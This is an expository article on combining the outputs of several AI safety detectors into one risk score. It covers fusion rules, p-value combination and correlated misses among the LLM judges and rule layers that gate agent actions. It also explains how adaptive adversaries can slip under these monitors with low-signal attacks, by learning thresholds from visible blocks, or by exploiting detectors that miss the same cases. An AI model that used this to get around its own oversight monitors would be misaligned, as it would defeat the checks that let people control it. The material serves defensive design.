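# Aggregated risk scores from several AI safety detectors: how they fail against adaptive adversaries and which aggregation rules hold up

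## What an aggregated risk score is and what it assumes

An aggregated risk score is a single number that a safety system computes from the outputs of several detectors, using a formula called the fusion rule. A detector is any component that reads an input, an output or an action and returns a score or verdict about its risk. It may be a list of forbidden text patterns, a small trained classifier, or a language model prompted to assess the risk. When the aggregated score passes a set threshold, the system acts. Network security teams used such scores before language model developers adopted the design to catch dangerous requests and destructive actions by AI agents.

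One reason to combine detectors is that every detector misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones, and detectors of different kinds may make different mistakes. Another is that a combined score can pick up a case in which no single detector found much. Adversaries can try to counter this with a low-signal attack, in which each detector, step or source shows only weak evidence.

### One case from detector to alarm

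Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for intrusions, receive more alerts than they can read, and most of the alerts are false. Risk-based alerting, which dates from 2018, is a response to this overload. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, illustrate it with a crashing PDF reader, a newly created user account and heavy outbound traffic. None of these events justifies an analyst's time on its own, but if all three occur on the same machine within one day, they may mean that malware has got in and is sending data out.

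Splunk, the software company that did most to popularise the method, documents the steps. A detection rule searches the raw logs and, when it finds a match, writes a finding to a shared index. Each finding carries a score, which puts very different observations on a common scale. In Splunk's example, a rule with an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70 gives a score of 56 (80 × 0.70). The default scores run from 20 for "info" to 100 for "critical", though Splunk says this range is not an industry standard. Operators can add multipliers, such as 1.5 for a user with administrator rights.

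One of Splunk's built-in rules adds up all of a user's or machine's scores from the past 24 hours and sends the case to an analyst if the total exceeds 100. An operator who finds this too sensitive can raise the limit to 200.

Suppose the PDF crash scores 20 and the new account and the outbound traffic score 40 each. The total is 100, which does not exceed the threshold of 100, so no analyst reviews the case. If the machine belongs to an administrator, the 1.5 multiplier raises the total to 150 and an analyst gets the case. The three observations are the same in both versions, so the different outcome comes from the multiplier, a constant that someone chose.

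Another weakness of addition is that it counts repeats of one observation as separate observations. In an example that Splunk gives for a different purpose, a test server that has nothing wrong with it reaches a score of 480 from six alerts, all from one rule that looks for personal data. Splunk sets no upper limit on the total.

Besides sending a case to human review, a system can block it, escalate it to a slower and more accurate detector, or just log it.

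### The same path around language models and agents

Developers of language models use detectors to monitor exchanges between users and the model. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the reply. An exchange classifier reads both together, which helps when a reply looks harmless on its own. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed those numbers.

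Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a first threshold, the system passes the exchange to a classifier made from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two outputs:

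final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The common scale here is the logit, the logarithm of the odds that a detector assigns to harm. A logit of zero means even odds, and a positive logit means harm is more likely than not. In a trial on a month of real traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the probe's many false alarms don't affect the user, because escalated exchanges go to a better detector instead of being refused. Splunk's risk points only accumulate, but in a weighted average of logits, a strongly negative logit from one detector can cancel a moderately positive one from another.

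Other designs differ more in their detectors than in their formulas. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) computes a weighted sum of three numbers for each prompt: a trained classifier's confidence, the prompt's similarity to stored attacks, and the output of a general textual-inference model. It blocks prompts that score at or above a threshold and sends a prompt to a human reviewer when the score is close to the threshold or the three detectors disagree. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) has four LLM judges (language models asked for a verdict) rate each prompt from 0 to 10, then merges the ratings into a joint risk score.

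Agents, language models that act through tools, need a check on each action before it runs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) examined a rule layer of 174 text patterns and several LLM judges, each of which reads the proposed action and returns allow, warn, block or review. Anthropic's auto mode, which lets Claude act without asking the user to approve every step, checks what the agent reads as well as what it does. A probe scans files, web pages and tool results and attaches a warning to suspicious ones, while a separate classifier judges each action before it runs.

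Stacks like these may never compute a total, but they still have a fusion rule. If any one layer can stop an action, the rule is to take the most severe verdict.

### Error rates and p-values

Suppose a team tests a score on 1,000 harmless cases and 50 harmful ones. At the chosen threshold, the system flags 10 harmless cases and misses 5 harmful ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 1%. Its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it does not flag, is 10%. With a higher threshold, it might flag only 2 harmless cases but miss 15 harmful ones, for rates of 0.2% and 30%. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Because harm is rare in real traffic, even a 1% false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

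Counting catches and misses can involve an unstated decision. One of the judges in Yang's study answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. Those answers are catches if a person is waiting to review the actions, and misses otherwise. Switching between the two ways of counting reversed five of the study's conclusions.

Raw scores from different detectors are hard to compare. A 7 out of 10 from an LLM judge and a logit of 1.2 from a probe have no common unit. One remedy is to ask how unusual each score would be for a harmless case. The answer is the p-value, the probability that a harmless case would score at least as high as the one observed. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, estimate it from a calibration set of n harmless cases, of which k score at least as high as the new case:

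p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

With 999 harmless calibration cases, 4 of which score at least as high as the new case, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The calculation uses no harmful cases, so this does not mean the new case is 99.5% likely to be harmful. If the detector stays fixed and new harmless cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, a system that acts whenever p is at most 0.01 will flag at most 1% of harmless cases on average. In Bista and colleagues' system, a case with p above 0.10 passes, one between 0.01 and 0.10 goes to an analyst, and one between 0.005 and 0.01 goes to a specialist. The system blocks anything at 0.005 or below, though staff can reverse the block.

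Enforcing the limit on false alarms can greatly increase the miss rate. On a collection of legitimate, spam and phishing emails, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the detector and a target false-positive rate of 1%, an ordinarily tuned threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate mail. The p-value method reduced this to 0.8%, but the miss rate doubled from 6.2% to 12.5%. For GPT-4o, the miss rate rose from 11.3% to 43.6%. The misses increased because the scores were coarse. Asked for a probability, these two older models returned only 11 and 10 distinct values across the whole collection, so moving to the next stricter threshold stopped flagging a large block of emails at once. Averaging three GPT-4o runs produced 105 distinct values and a miss rate of 26.8%, with false positives still at about 0.5%. A fusion rule that takes LLM judges as inputs has to work with scores this coarse.

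### What an adversary may know or control

All these rates describe cases that nobody tailored to the defence. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who knows or learns how the defence works and tailors cases to it. The damage depends on the information and other resources the attacker has.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) lists five things an attacker may know about a single classifier: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and type of decision function, the exact parameters, and the classifier's feedback. For an aggregated score, the counterparts are the detectors, the fusion rule and its weights, the threshold, and the refusals or delays the attacker can observe. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses three broader categories of attacker knowledge. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the system, black-box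 attacks assume little or none beyond perhaps the ability to submit queries, and grey-box attacks fall in between. NIST classes attacks that take the defence into account as white-box.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude against machine learning systems, objects to how machine learning papers use the word "adaptive". Security researchers assume that the attacker knows the defence, and reserve the word for attackers who revise their attempts after seeing earlier responses. The survey grades query access separately, as none, one query, a fixed number or unlimited. The distinction is useful for risk scores because knowledge and feedback can substitute for each other. An attacker who knows every weight may need few attempts, but one who knows none may still learn a good deal from many refusals. Each visible block reveals that the fused score passed the threshold, while a silent log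 entry reveals nothing, so the choice of response affects how much an attacker can learn about the scoring that led to it.

Secrecy offers little protection. Splunk's manual lists the default limit and time window, and Cunningham and colleagues published the weights of their final score. Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume they can keep very little fully secret.

In Yang's threat model, the attacker writes the text of the proposed action, and the gates read only that text, so the attacker controls the input to every detector in the stack. The attacker is still constrained, because an attack edited until it looks harmless may no longer work. Anthropic argues that probes add another obstacle, because an attacker can craft the text but has a much harder time steering the activations it produces. That is a reason to mix kinds of detectors, though experiments are needed to test how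 well this obstacle holds up against a determined attacker.

### Three assumptions

The appeal of stacking detectors rests on the assumption that their errors are independent. If three detectors each miss 10% of harmful cases, their errors are independent, and any one of them can raise the alarm, then the joint miss rate (the share of harmful cases that all three miss) is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same calculation to ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time and gets a joint failure rate of one in ten billion. It also considers the case where all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, which gives a joint failure rate of 10%, the same as using one safeguard.

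*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, multiplies the estimated bypass rates of four of its layers to get 0.045%, which it labels an idealized best case. A stack's joint miss rate cannot exceed that of its best detector, but it can be far higher than the product of the detectors' miss rates. Yang found that two LLM judges together missed 5.2% of harmful actions, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates gives 1.1%. The joint rate can also fall slightly below the product, as it did when Yang paired the rule layer with one judge. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. If three independent detectors each flag 1% of harmless cases and any one can raise the alarm, the stack flags almost 3% of them.

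Every measured miss rate also assumes that future attacks will resemble the test data. Biggio and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an intelligent adversary deliberately violates it. It can also fail when nobody is trying to evade detection, as happened in Yang's study. The rule layer there missed 6.1% of harmful actions in a collection that its developers had used to patch it, but 52.9% in an outside collection covering areas the rules did not target, such as cloud credentials and databases. The p-value avoids part of this problem because it depends only on what harmless cases look like, which a new attack method does not change. However, it limits only false alarms and gives no guarantee about misses.

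Risk-based alerting also assumes that weak evidence adds up. Uetz and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis and tested it on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four testbeds, all containing simulated attacks. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking alerts by severity alone scored 0.72 on average. Ranking them by a weighted mean of five signals, with the weights for each dataset fitted on the others, scored 0.92. The dataset with the rarest true alerts had 44 among 9,186. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 for severity alone.

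This is good evidence that combining signals helps against attackers who ignore the scoring, but weaker evidence that simply accumulating alerts does. Counting the alerts a machine produced within a minute averaged 0.81 but fell to 0.33, worse than chance, on one dataset. Counting the different detection rules that fired within an hour averaged 0.87 and beat chance on all eight datasets. Several kinds of evidence seem to be more useful than many pieces of the same kind, which fits the case of the test server with its 480 points.

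None of the simulated attackers tried to keep the score down. Uetz and colleagues expect that informed attackers could partly succeed at this, though they note that a single attack step often triggers several rules at once, which makes the score hard to keep low. The sum can reveal an attack only if the attack leaves more traces, or more varied ones, than ordinary activity does, so it fails against an attacker who can keep every trace at the level of harmless background activity.

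## How fusion rules turn several scores into one

The fusion rule determines how faint an attack's traces must be to escape detection. Five mildly suspicious scores can raise an alarm under one rule and pass under another, even when both rules flag the same share of harmless cases. If the designer knows how an attack will affect the detectors, one rule is provably the best. The others are easiest to understand as ways to combine scores without that knowledge.

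### The best rule against a known attack

The likelihood ratio of a set of detector outputs is the probability of those outputs if the case is harmful, divided by their probability if it is harmless. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratios gives the lowest possible miss rate at a given false positive rate, a result known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

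A fusion rule must choose which combinations of detector outputs to flag without exceeding a permitted false positive rate. Each combination has a likelihood ratio, which is how often harmful cases produce it divided by how often harmless cases do. The rule catches the most harmful cases if it flags the combinations with the highest ratios first and stops when it reaches the permitted rate.

If the detectors' outputs are independent, both among harmful cases and among harmless ones, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add:

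score = Σ log [ P(outputᵢ | harmful) / P(outputᵢ | harmless) ]

For detectors that output only yes or no, each term depends on two error rates. The 2025 thesis *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes this version, called the Chair-Varshney rule. For a detector with miss rate m and false positive rate f, an alarm adds log((1 − m)/f) and no alarm adds log(m/(1 − f)), which is negative for any useful detector.

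Suppose a strong detector misses 10% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, while two weak detectors each miss 50% and flag 10%. In natural logarithms, an alarm from the strong detector adds 4.5 to the score and its silence subtracts 2.3. A weak detector's alarm adds 1.6 and its silence subtracts 0.6. The score is 3.3 if only the strong detector fires and 0.9 if only the two weak ones fire. A majority vote passes the first case and flags the second, even though the first has the higher score. It flags 1.2% of harmless cases and misses 30% of harmful ones, both worse than the strong detector alone. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) explains that majority voting is generally optimal only when the voters are equally reliable, the possible answers are equally likely beforehand and all errors cost the same.

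Lowering the threshold so that two weak alarms are also enough would cut the miss rate to 7.5% and raise the false positive rate to 2%. No fixed threshold gives a rate between 1% and 2%, because n yes-or-no detectors can produce at most 2ⁿ different likelihood ratios, as *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) points out. To minimise expected cost, the system should act when the likelihood ratio exceeds

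(P(harmless) × cost of a false alarm) / (P(harmful) × cost of a miss)

If one case in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act only when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 10 (a natural log of 2.3). It should then act whenever the strong detector fires, but not when only two weak detectors fire.

All these numbers depend on how harmful cases behave, which an adaptive adversary controls. Suppose an attacker finds a style of attack that the strong detector misses 90% of the time. When that detector doesn't flag a case, that is now almost no evidence of safety and should subtract only 0.1 from the score. But the rule, which was optimal for the old attacks, still subtracts 2.3 and so makes the new attack look safer than it is.

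### Weighted sums, means and maxima

Most deployed systems use something simpler, a weighted sum of scores:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A weighted sum is still the optimal rule if each detector's score follows a normal distribution and an attack raises its mean without changing its spread. The best weight for each detector is then the size of the rise divided by the variance, so choosing weights requires predicting how far an attack will raise each score. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of the TrojAI research programme on finding models with hidden backdoors, describes learning the weights from examples by linear regression on the detectors' confidences. With this method, a designer doesn't have to guess the weights, but it assumes that future attacks will resemble the training examples.

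A mean is a weighted sum with equal weights. When the number of detectors is fixed, dividing by that number only rescales the threshold. The division matters when the number of scores varies, for instance when a system averages over the turns of a conversation.

*SRD-GUARD* takes the plain mean of its four judges' ratings so that one judge's error or bias has less influence. Averaging also weakens a correct alarm raised by only one judge. A prompt rated 10 by one judge and 0 by the other three averages 2.5, so it counts as less risky than a prompt that all four rate 3.

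The maximum rule uses the highest detector score as the combined score. The combined score exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one detector's score does, so the rule is equivalent to giving every detector a veto. The scores must be on a common scale, since otherwise the detector with the widest range of outputs will decide most cases.

### Votes

The any-detector veto is one end of a family called k-of-n voting, in which the system acts when at least k of its n detectors raise an alarm. At the other end, all n must agree. For independent detectors that each flag a share f of harmless cases, the vote as a whole flags

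Σ C(n, j) f ʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors out of n. Replacing f with the share of harmful cases that each detector catches gives the share that the vote catches. The table applies this to five independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless cases and miss 30% of harmful ones.

| Alarms needed | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
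|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 16.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 47.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 83.2% |

In these rows, requiring two alarms gives a tenth of a single detector's false positives and about a tenth of its misses. The rows don't compare the rules fairly, though, because a stricter vote allows each detector to be made more sensitive.

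Real stacks can raise more false alarms than such arithmetic suggests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a language model. They set each safeguard that had an adjustable threshold to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. They predicted from the safeguards' separately measured false positive rates that the full stack would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Part of the problem is that a threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts gave a different false positive rate on another. Interactions between safeguards may also contribute, since some alter the prompt that later ones receive.

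The right k depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that had to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. They defined the loss as the share of good items rejected plus a weight times the share of bad items accepted, and varied the weight from 0.25 to 4. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing k according to the weight, while still treating the models' errors as independent, cut this to 52.50 on held-out items. As the weight on bad approvals rose, the best rule required more approvals, which for a safety stack means that fewer alarms should be enough to stop an action.

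A vote also discards how strong each alarm was, which is why combining scores generally works better than combining votes. But a score also loses some of what the detector observed. Vuursteen, van der Vaart and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies*, worked out the loss for m independent data sets that all contain the same faint signal, spread over many dimensions. Combining one number from each set reduces the squared size of the smallest detectable signal by a factor of about √m, while pooling the raw data reduces it by a factor of m. With 20 data sets, those factors are roughly 4.5 and 20, and no standard fusion rule can make up the difference. Detectors that all read the same text are not independent data sets, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that one model reading all the raw evidence could catch attacks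 too faint for any formula applied to separate scores to detect.

### Combining p-values

A designer who has no examples of attacks can still combine the detectors' p-values. Statisticians have been combining p-values since the 1930s, mostly to pool the results of separate studies. Three classic rules each turn n independent p-values into one combined p-value:

- Tippett: p = 1 − (1 − smallest pᵢ)ⁿ.
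- Fisher: compute −2 Σ ln pᵢ and find how often a chi-squared variable with 2n degrees of freedom is at least that large.
- Stouffer: convert each pᵢ into a z-score, the point on the standard normal curve that has probability pᵢ above it. Compute Σ zᵢ / √n and find how often a standard normal variable is at least that large.

Tippett's rule is the any-detector veto, adjusted for the number of detectors. Fisher's rule amounts to multiplying the p-values. Stouffer's rule adds normal scores, which can be weighted, and the weighted sum is divided by √(Σ wᵢ²). *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) uses Stouffer's rule with equal weights to pool signals within a region.

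Voting can also be done with p-values. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes Tippett's rule as a special case of Wilkinson's rule, which uses the r-th smallest p-value. With five detectors and r = 3, Wilkinson's rule is a 3-of-5 vote, because the third smallest p-value is at or below a limit exactly when at least three of the five p-values are.

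Suppose a system combines the p-values from five independent detectors and acts when the combined p-value is at most 0.01, which gives a false positive rate of 1%. In case A, one detector returns a p-value of 0.001 and the other four return 0.5, the middle of the range for harmless cases. In case B, all five return 0.1.

For case A, Tippett's rule gives a p-value of 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.005. Fisher's statistic is −2(ln 0.001 + 4 ln 0.5) = 19.4, which has a p-value of 0.036 under a chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. Stouffer's z-scores are 3.09 for the first detector and 0 for each of the others, so the combined value is 3.09/√5 = 1.38, with a p-value of 0.084. For case B, the z-scores are all 1.28, and Stouffer's combined value is 2.87, with a p-value of 0.002.

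The last two columns of the table show the largest p-value that sets off the alarm, first when one detector reacts and the other four stay at 0.5, then when all five return the same value.

| Rule | Case A | Case B | Needed from one detector | Needed from all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tippett (smallest p) | 0.005 | 0.41 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Fisher | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.00015 | 0.098 |
| Stouffer | 0.084 | 0.002 | 0.0000001 | 0.149 |
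| Third smallest p (3-of-5 vote) | 0.50 | 0.009 | impossible | 0.106 |
| Largest p (all must agree) | 0.031 | 0.00001 | impossible | 0.398 |

Tippett's rule detects the single strong signal but barely responds to the five weak ones. Stouffer's rule does the opposite. Fisher's rule falls between them. At this threshold it flags neither case, though it only narrowly misses case B. At a 5% false positive rate it would flag both.

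The rule based on the largest p-value is by far the most sensitive to case B. It is also the easiest to defeat, because a single p-value of 0.9 raises the combined value to at least 0.59, whatever the other detectors return.

The amount of calibration data also limits what these rules can catch. With 999 harmless calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. In this example, it would take nearly 7,000 cases for one detector alone to trigger Fisher's rule, and about ten million for Stouffer's.

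The rules respond differently when some detectors find a case unusually innocent. If the other four detectors in case A return 0.9 instead of 0.5, Tippett's result stays at 0.005, Fisher's rises to 0.145 and Stouffer's rises to 0.82. A p-value close to 1 has a large negative z-score, which can cancel a strong alarm in Stouffer's rule. Its logarithm is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to Fisher's sum. *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (2025) describes an analysis in which this kind of cancellation left a weighted version of Stouffer's rule with almost no power.

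### Why no rule is best against every attack

No single one of these rules is best against every attack. This follows from a result that Allan Birnbaum proved in 1954, which *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) uses as its starting point. A rule is monotone if lowering any p-value never makes the combined result less suspicious. Birnbaum showed that every monotone rule is optimal against some kind of departure from harmless behaviour, so the choice of rule depends on which kind of departure one expects an attack to produce.

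Heard and Rubin-Delanchy identify the bets by working backwards from each formula to the attack for which it is the likelihood ratio rule. For Fisher's rule, suppose that the p-values of harmful cases have the density a·pᵃ⁻¹, with a between 0 and 1. This density climbs steeply near zero, so very small p-values are common. Harmless p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a density of 1. The log-likelihood ratio for n detectors is then

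n ln a − (1 − a) Σ ln pᵢ

which rises and falls with Fisher's statistic. Fisher's rule is therefore the best one for this attack. Stouffer's is the best when the detectors' scores are normal and an attack raises all of them by the same amount.

Tippett's rule is optimal only against a much odder attack, in which one detector's p-value is surprisingly small and the others look like harmless values that happen never to fall below it. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy conclude that the rule is very difficult to justify in practice. That seems too harsh for safety systems, where an attack may well trip only one detector. If each of the n detectors is equally likely to be the one that reacts, the exact likelihood ratio is the average of the n individual ratios. One very large ratio dominates this average, so Tippett's rule is a reasonable approximation, though not strictly optimal.

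A fusion rule can perform poorly when harmful cases don't produce the pattern of p-values it suits. In a simulation by Heard and Rubin-Delanchy in which harmful cases often produced very small p-values, Fisher's rule did best. When they reversed the setup, so that high p-values were rare but very low ones were not especially common, Fisher's rule performed poorly and Tippett's could barely tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Pearson's rule, which sums −ln(1 − pᵢ) and is most sensitive to the largest p-value, did best in this second setup. That setup is closer to a low-signal attack, in which the attacker avoids any striking score but cannot make every score ordinary.

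Fang, Chang and Tseng (2022), in *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals*, combined between 10 and 80 p-values and varied how many carried a signal. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fisher's rule beat the alternatives when more than half carried a signal. When fewer than about 30% did, adaptive versions that add up only the smallest p-values were clearly better. Stouffer's rule wins with frequent signals in case B but did not in this study, which used two-sided p-values that treat unusually low scores as suspicious as well as unusually high ones. Risk detectors normally count only high scores, which suits Stouffer's rule better. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) also found Fisher's rule competitive against departures spread over many coordinates, but it was the weakest method in the study against concentrated ones.

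### Running two rules side by side

A designer who doesn't want to rely on one pattern of scores can run two rules and flag a case if either rule does. If Tippett's and Stouffer's rules each have a false positive rate of 1%, the pair flags at most 2% of harmless cases. To keep the total at or below 1%, the designer can set each rule's rate to 0.5%. The pair then still flags both case A, with a combined p-value just under 0.005, and case B, with a combined p-value of 0.002. Fisher's rule with a 1% false positive rate flags neither.

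Covering two very different kinds of attack modestly reduces sensitivity to each. A lone detector now has to reach a p-value of 0.001 instead of 0.002, and five equal p-values have to reach 0.125 instead of 0.149.

Splitting the allowance is slightly wasteful, because the two rules sometimes flag the same harmless case. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) pairs a sum rule with a maximum rule and merges their p-values with the Cauchy combination test. This test averages tan(π(0.5 − p)) over the two rules and converts the result back into a p-value. Small p-values produce very large terms, so one small p-value is usually enough to make the merged p-value small. Merging Tippett's and Stouffer's results this way gives about 0.009 for case A and 0.004 for case B.

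A p-value close to 1 produces an equally large negative term, which can cancel a real alarm. Fang and colleagues avoid this by capping p-values at 0.99. The cap raises the false positive rate by at most about 2% of its value, so a nominal 5% becomes at most 5.1%. In their simulations, Fisher's rule combined with one of its adaptive versions performed nearly as well as the better of the two, whether signals were rare or frequent. Adding a third rule based on the smallest p-value helped when only one detector carried a signal, but greatly reduced detection when many did. All the rules share one false-alarm allowance, so adding another is worthwhile only if it catches a kind of attack that the others miss.

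### An application to image classifiers

Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, applied these rules to out-of-distribution detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike a model's training data. They took 14 published detectors for an image classifier, used ordinary images to convert each score into a p-value, and combined the p-values. They chose p-value rules because nobody can compute the optimal likelihood ratio without knowing what unfamiliar images will look like.

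Fisher's rule had an average AUROC of 0.898 across eight collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.896 for Stouffer's and 0.885 for Tippett's. The best single detector reached 0.884, and the rule based on the largest p-value only 0.865. Much of the gain over the best single detector came from simply combining scores, since a plain mean of standardised scores reached 0.893.

The stronger argument for fusion is that it performs more consistently across collections. The best single detector scored 0.984 on images of textures but only 0.696 on the hardest collection, where Fisher's rule scored 0.758. No fusion rule was best on every collection, as Tippett's rule scored higher than Fisher's on textures (0.972 to 0.964) but lower on another collection (0.809 to 0.843).

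Dadalto and colleagues also searched the 14 detectors for the best group of four. That group reached 0.914 and included a detector that averaged only 0.826 on its own, below most of the others. Finding the group required labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, which a defender facing a new attack would not have.

These images came from ordinary collections, and nobody had altered them to fool the detectors. The 14 p-values for one image tend to rise and fall together, so the standard chi-squared calculation gives the wrong false positive rate. Dadalto and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the chi-squared distribution. The correction changes the threshold but not the ranking of the images, so the AUROC stays the same.

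## How far detectors fail together

Most of the calculations so far treat detectors as independent, but detectors that read the same text often miss the same cases. For a pair of detectors, adding the correlation between their misses is enough to correct the joint miss rate.

### The joint miss rate of two detectors

Give each harmful case a 1 if a detector misses it and a 0 if not. The average of these values is the detector's miss rate, p. For two detectors, the product of their values is 1 only when both miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate. An average product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. A value that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

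joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation φ (phi) is 0 when the misses are independent, positive when the detectors tend to miss the same cases, and negative when they tend to miss different ones.

Two of the LLM judges in Yang's study of checks on agent actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus, each missed 59 of 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. Both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Solving the formula for φ gives (0.0518 − 0.0111) / 0.0943, or 0.43. Opus missed 49% of the actions that Haiku missed and 6% of those that Haiku caught.

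The rule layer in the same study missed 13.4% of the actions. Seven actions (1.3%) got past both the rule layer and Opus. If their errors were independent, we would expect 1.4%, so φ is very slightly below zero.

The same φ multiplies the joint miss rate by more, relative to independent errors, when the detectors are more accurate. If both judges missed only 1% of harmful actions and φ stayed at 0.43, the joint miss rate would be 0.44%, which is 44 times the rate for independent errors. For the real pair, the factor was below 5. When two detectors have the same small miss rate, their joint miss rate is roughly φ times that rate, so for a given φ the second detector catches a roughly fixed share of the first one's misses, however accurate both become.

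Phi has a ceiling below 1 when the miss rates differ, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two. If p₁ is the smaller rate, putting it on the left of the formula and solving for φ gives

φ_max = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) )

A third judge, GPT-5.5, missed only eight actions when requests for human review count as catches, as they do in all the figures above. Haiku missed six of those eight. The φ for this pair is 0.25, and the highest φ possible with miss rates of 1.4% and 10.5% is 0.35. The pair's misses therefore overlap almost as much as they can, even though a φ of 0.25 looks like weak dependence. φ also has a lower limit, which is −0.11 for two detectors that each miss 10%, because the joint miss rate cannot be negative.

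Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the formula also requires both detectors to evaluate the same input. If an attacker writes a separate prompt for each detector, the correlation between the detectors' misses measures whether the same harmful requests can get past each detector in some wording. It doesn't give the chance that one prompt passes both. The formula can also fail if one safeguard rewrites a prompt before the next one processes it.

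When any one detector can raise the alarm, a system has fewer false alarms if its detectors' false alarms are correlated. On 246 harmless actions, Yang's rule layer and a DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, six of them on the same actions. Together they flagged 28 harmless actions, compared with about 33 if their errors had been independent.

### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang's collection contains 1,119 labelled actions: 560 that a system should block, 379 that it should allow and 180 that it should only warn about. The rule layer and four judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) assessed every action. The provider answered 50 of the 112 Opus batches with an older version, Opus 4.8. The judges received each action's type, tool, content and parameters. Yang withheld the written description of each case because it often named the threat.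 Nobody adapted the actions to get past the detectors.

Yang reports every result under both a lenient count, which treats requests for human review as catches, and a strict count, which treats them as misses. Under the strict count, the correlation (φ) was between 0.33 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and all six correlations were statistically significant. For the four pairings of the rule layer with a judge, φ was between −0.03 and 0.05, and none of the correlations was significant.

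To express how much a stack gains from its extra detectors, Yang converts its joint miss rate into "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent detectors that would have the same joint miss rate if each had the stack's typical miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the detectors' miss rates. For Haiku and Opus under the lenient count, n is ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105, or 1.32, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent one would have. For the rule layer and Opus, n is 2.06.

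When two detectors have different miss rates, n is above 1 even if their misses overlap completely. The weaker detector then misses everything the better one misses, so the joint miss rate equals the better detector's rate, which is below g. Yang therefore reports the value of n under complete overlap, called the floor, beside each result. For GPT-5.5 and Haiku under the lenient count, n is 1.40 and the floor is 1.31, so the pair is hardly better than GPT-5.5 alone.

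The table gives results under the strict count.

| Stack | Actions that all members missed | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 + Haiku | 31 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules + Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules + all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

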